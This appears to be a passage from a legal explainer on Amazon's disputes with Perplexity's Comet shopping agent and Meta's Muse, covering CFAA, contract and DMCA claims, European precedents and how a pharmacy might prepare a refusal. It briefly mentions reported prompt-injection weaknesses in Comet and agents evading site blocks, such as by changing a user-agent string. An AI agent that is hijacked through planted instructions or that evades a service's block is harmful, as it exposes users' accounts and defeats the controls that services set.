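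### How the court treated the earlier cases

Amazon relied mainly on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power ran a website that combined people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' permission, it had promotional messages sent through Facebook. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its network addresses. Power continued, and the court held it liable under the CFAA.

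The judges in that case compared Power to someone who has a friend's key to a safe deposit box but arrives at the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank has thrown that person out, the friend's permission isn't enough to let them back in. The precedent strongly favored Amazon, which had also sent warnings and put up a block.

In August the court distinguished the case because the 2016 judges had concentrated on authorisation and assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers. This is a fair reading, but the result is odd. An operator can ignore a written refusal if the customer's computer sends the requests, yet it may be liable if its own computers send them.

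The definition of access came from *Van Buren v. United States*. A Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. In 2021, the Supreme Court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to enter that part of the system and his reason for doing so didn't matter. Perplexity used the case to argue that access means getting into the system itself, not merely receiving data from it.

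Perplexity also cited *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court decision about a browser extension that recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users' browsers and passed it on to BrandTotal. The district court found that this did not involve access to Facebook's computers. The Ninth Circuit thought this comparison imperfect too, because the Assistant clicks and navigates rather than only collecting data.

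### What the ruling leaves open

Smith's opinion is expressly limited to the Assistant on Amazon's website and the evidence then before the court. The judges didn't consider whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough that Perplexity itself would be gaining entry. They left tort claims open and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms it sets for its users.

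The decision also concerned only the temporary injunction. The judges found Amazon's evidence of urgent harm weak, but a trial could produce better evidence. Amazon said that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the court considered this too abstract and noted that customers had chosen to use the Assistant. Amazon's security expert hadn't fully reproduced the risks that other researchers had reported, according to Perplexity, and only one of the examples involved a shopping website.

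Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Lower federal courts in California, Washington and seven other states must now follow the August ruling, but courts elsewhere can disagree with it.

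Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with its own servers' activity. Amazon still has to prove this. The allegation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depended on the premise that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. If Amazon can show that they do, or that those servers control the Assistant more closely than the judges understood, it can ask for a different answer without overturning the ruling.

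### The customer's choice and the shop's control

Perplexity's supporters were worried about journalism and research as well as shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), points out that journalists and researchers use browser extensions and automated tools to study online platforms. Volunteers often give these tools access to their own accounts. If ignoring a platform's refusal were a hacking offence, the platform could threaten to have the people investigating it prosecuted.

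Perplexity's own argument is about competition. It claims that customers have a right to choose their own AI assistant and that Amazon is protecting its advertising business (Sriram and Nair, 2025). An agent that goes straight to the cheapest vitamin D skips sponsored products. Amazon also has its own agents. Rufus recommends products and manages a customer's basket, and Buy For Me lets people buy from other brands' shops inside Amazon's app. In January 2026, some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products in Buy For Me without asking them.

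Trade groups for retailers, publishers and airlines also filed briefs supporting Amazon, including the News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' group. These businesses have spent heavily on their websites and want to decide how other companies' software uses them. Kaba's letter gives the example that Comet didn't let customers add a product to an upcoming delivery, an option Amazon offers that can save a separate shipment. Kaba also cites security reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and phishing, and objects that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. Perplexity says it keeps users' credentials on their own devices.

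The security argument justifies requiring agents to identify themselves, since Amazon can't investigate a hijacked agent it can't detect. It is a weaker reason for excluding every agent a customer might choose. Amazon asked for both, so Perplexity could expect to lose access as soon as its agent identified itself. European banking rules solve this problem by requiring software to identify itself and limiting the reasons for refusing it, but American law has no similar rules for shops and agent operators. Educated Guesswork observes that a browser agent can use a site through its ordinary buttons and links without the site's approval, which gives an operator little reason to negotiate.

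### Whether a hosted agent would fare worse

Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026, a month after the ruling. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as running on a dedicated cloud computer with its own browser. The difference could decide a case under the CFAA.

| | Comet's Assistant | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Where the browser runs | On the customer's computer | On a cloud computer that Meta provides |
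| Which computer sends requests to Amazon | The customer's | The one that Meta provides |
| Where the customer's login is kept | On the customer's device, according to Perplexity | In secure storage on the cloud computer |
| Whether it can work after the customer closes the app | Only while the customer's computer and browser are running | Yes |

The Ninth Circuit could say that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, but it couldn't say this of Meta's, because Meta's computers request the pages. Muse resembles Power Ventures in this respect, and Amazon has refused it just as clearly.

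Meta could reply that each customer has a separate machine and that a shopper shouldn't be treated as an intruder for renting a computer. A 2008 copyright case gives this argument some support. It concerned Cablevision, an American cable company that kept its customers' video recorders in its own building. A federal appeals court in New York held that the customer who pressed "record" made the copy, even though Cablevision owned the equipment. Meta also plans a version of Muse encrypted with a key that only the customer holds, so Meta couldn't look inside and the machine would seem more like the customer's own.

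No court has decided the point, but an operator that hosts its agent clearly runs a greater risk under the CFAA than one whose agent runs on customers' computers. Operators therefore have a reason to move their agents onto customers' computers, where services find them hardest to detect.

### Using terms of service against users and operators

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse AI assistant on September 20, after asking Meta to remove the store from it, according to GeekWire's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Constantin reports that people who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent's access broke the Conditions of Use they had accepted. She observes that the block and the new complaint against Perplexity both rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

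Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords". Both statements could be true, because Meta's software can keep a password where the language model can't read it but still on a computer that Meta runs. A customer who trusts Meta with the password may not mind, but Amazon has reason to object because it has to deal with the consequences if passwords leak.

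A contract binds only people who agreed to it. Customers usually agree when they open an account, by ticking a box or pressing a button next to a link to the terms. A link at the bottom of the page is much weaker evidence of agreement. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a Barnes & Noble customer to terms that the shop had only linked to on each page. If the pharmacy wants a rule about agents to bind its patients, it should show them the terms when they register and get their clear agreement.

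The contract lets the pharmacy suspend the patient's account without going to court. Suing makes less sense, because the patient is a customer. If the agent bought $40 of vitamins, the pharmacy also made a sale and would struggle to show any loss.

Holding the agent's operator to a service's conditions takes another step, since Meta didn't accept Amazon's conditions merely because one of its users did. Perplexity may be in a worse position, because it managed its own Amazon accounts in 2024 and presumably accepted the conditions to open them. hiQ's case shows how much an operator's own acceptance can matter. After hiQ succeeded under the CFAA, a lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022 hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and an order to stop scraping.

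If the operator never agreed to anything, the service can claim that the operator interfered with the service's contracts with users. The pharmacy would have to show that the operator knew about the ban on agents, deliberately led patients to break it and caused a loss. A letter like Kaba's makes knowledge easy to prove. Loss is harder to prove, but the cost of investigating a disguised agent might count.

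Contract claims also have limits when a service uses them to control information. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a web-scraping company. He held in part that X was trying to use private terms to control copying of its users' public posts, which is a matter for federal copyright law. A pharmacy might face the same objection if it sued over a copied catalogue, but not if it sued over an agent that placed orders in a patient's account.

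### Getting around a technical barrier

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It separately prohibits supplying a tool designed or marketed mainly for that purpose. An operator can therefore be liable for supplying the tool even if only its users enter the service, a situation that the August ruling left outside the CFAA.

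The closest precedent concerns Glider, a bot that ran on a player's own computer and played the early levels of *World of Warcraft* while the player did something else. The game's maker, Blizzard, banned bots in its terms and used software called Warden to detect them. MDY, the company that sold Glider, changed it to evade Warden and had sold about 120,000 licences by September 2008.

In 2010, the Ninth Circuit held that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard but didn't infringe its copyright, because the ban on bots had nothing to do with copying. MDY still violated the DMCA by selling a tool for getting past Warden, which controlled access to the live game world, with its moving scenery and sounds. The court sent Blizzard's claim of interference with contract back for trial because some facts were in dispute.

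Amazon could compare the 24-hour update to Comet with the changes to Glider if it can prove what the update was for, but the comparison fails in at least two ways. Comet is a general web browser, so Amazon would have to argue that one part of it was designed to defeat the block. And the DMCA protects copyrighted works, whereas Amazon mostly wants to protect customers' accounts and its checkout. Its product photographs and descriptions may be copyrighted, but customers are already allowed to see them.

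The barrier also has to actually block access. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had circumvented its robots.txt file. The judge compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't physically stop anyone from walking on the lawn. A login or a CAPTCHA is more likely to qualify because it withholds the page until the visitor does something. A block based on the user-agent string falls in between, since the server refuses the request but a visitor can get past the block by changing the string.

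### How Europe handled Ryanair's refusals

European courts have dealt for years with a similar conflict between the airline Ryanair, which wants passengers to book on its own website, and travel sites that want to search and book there for them. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered an online travel agency whose software copied Ryanair's fares and booked flights for customers. The agency had to tick a box accepting terms that prohibited this.

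Ryanair argued that the agency was competing unfairly. The court disagreed because customers benefit from comparing prices, and this outweighed Ryanair's wish to show them its own advertising and extras. It added that the answer could change if the agency had overcome a technical barrier, but it didn't consider a tick-box to be one.

Ryanair did better the next year at the EU's highest court, in a case against a Dutch comparison site that had also accepted the airline's terms before taking its fare data. The site argued that EU database law gave it a right to use the data regardless of the contract. The court held that this right applies only to databases that the law specially protects, so the owner of any other database can restrict its use by contract, subject to national law.

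EU criminal law also uses a barrier test. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise intentional access to a computer system without right when the intruder gets past a security measure, at least in cases that aren't minor. A European court hearing Amazon's case would probably focus less on whose computer sent the request than on whether Amazon's August 2025 block was a security measure and whether Comet got past it. This seems the better test for agents, because a company can't change the result just by moving its software from a cloud server to a laptop. But judges must decide how strong a barrier has to be, and a shop could put one up just to keep out price comparisons. The German court gave some protection against that by weighing the customer's interest.

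### Preparing a refusal before going to court

The pharmacy can improve its chances in a lawsuit before any agent misbehaves. It should keep the order history behind a login and have each patient accept terms that cover agents. It should refuse an operator in writing, because Power Ventures became liable only for what it did after Facebook's letter. It should also record the hours its staff spend on investigation and repairs, because 50 hours at $100 an hour would reach the CFAA's $5,000 threshold.

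The pharmacy should log which computer sent each request, because the Ninth Circuit's decision depended on that. If shopper.example signed the requests, the pharmacy has good evidence of which company sent them. For an unsigned request from a patient's home IP address, it may need the operator's records, which a court can order the operator to hand over during a lawsuit.

A lawsuit still makes sense only if the pharmacy can find the agent's operator and the operator has money. Amazon could afford to pursue Perplexity for more than a year, but a pharmacy with two shops could spend more on the first month of a lawsuit than it earns from vitamins in a year. If a patient runs an open-source agent at home, the patient may be the only operator, and the pharmacy's only practical remedy is to close the patient's account.
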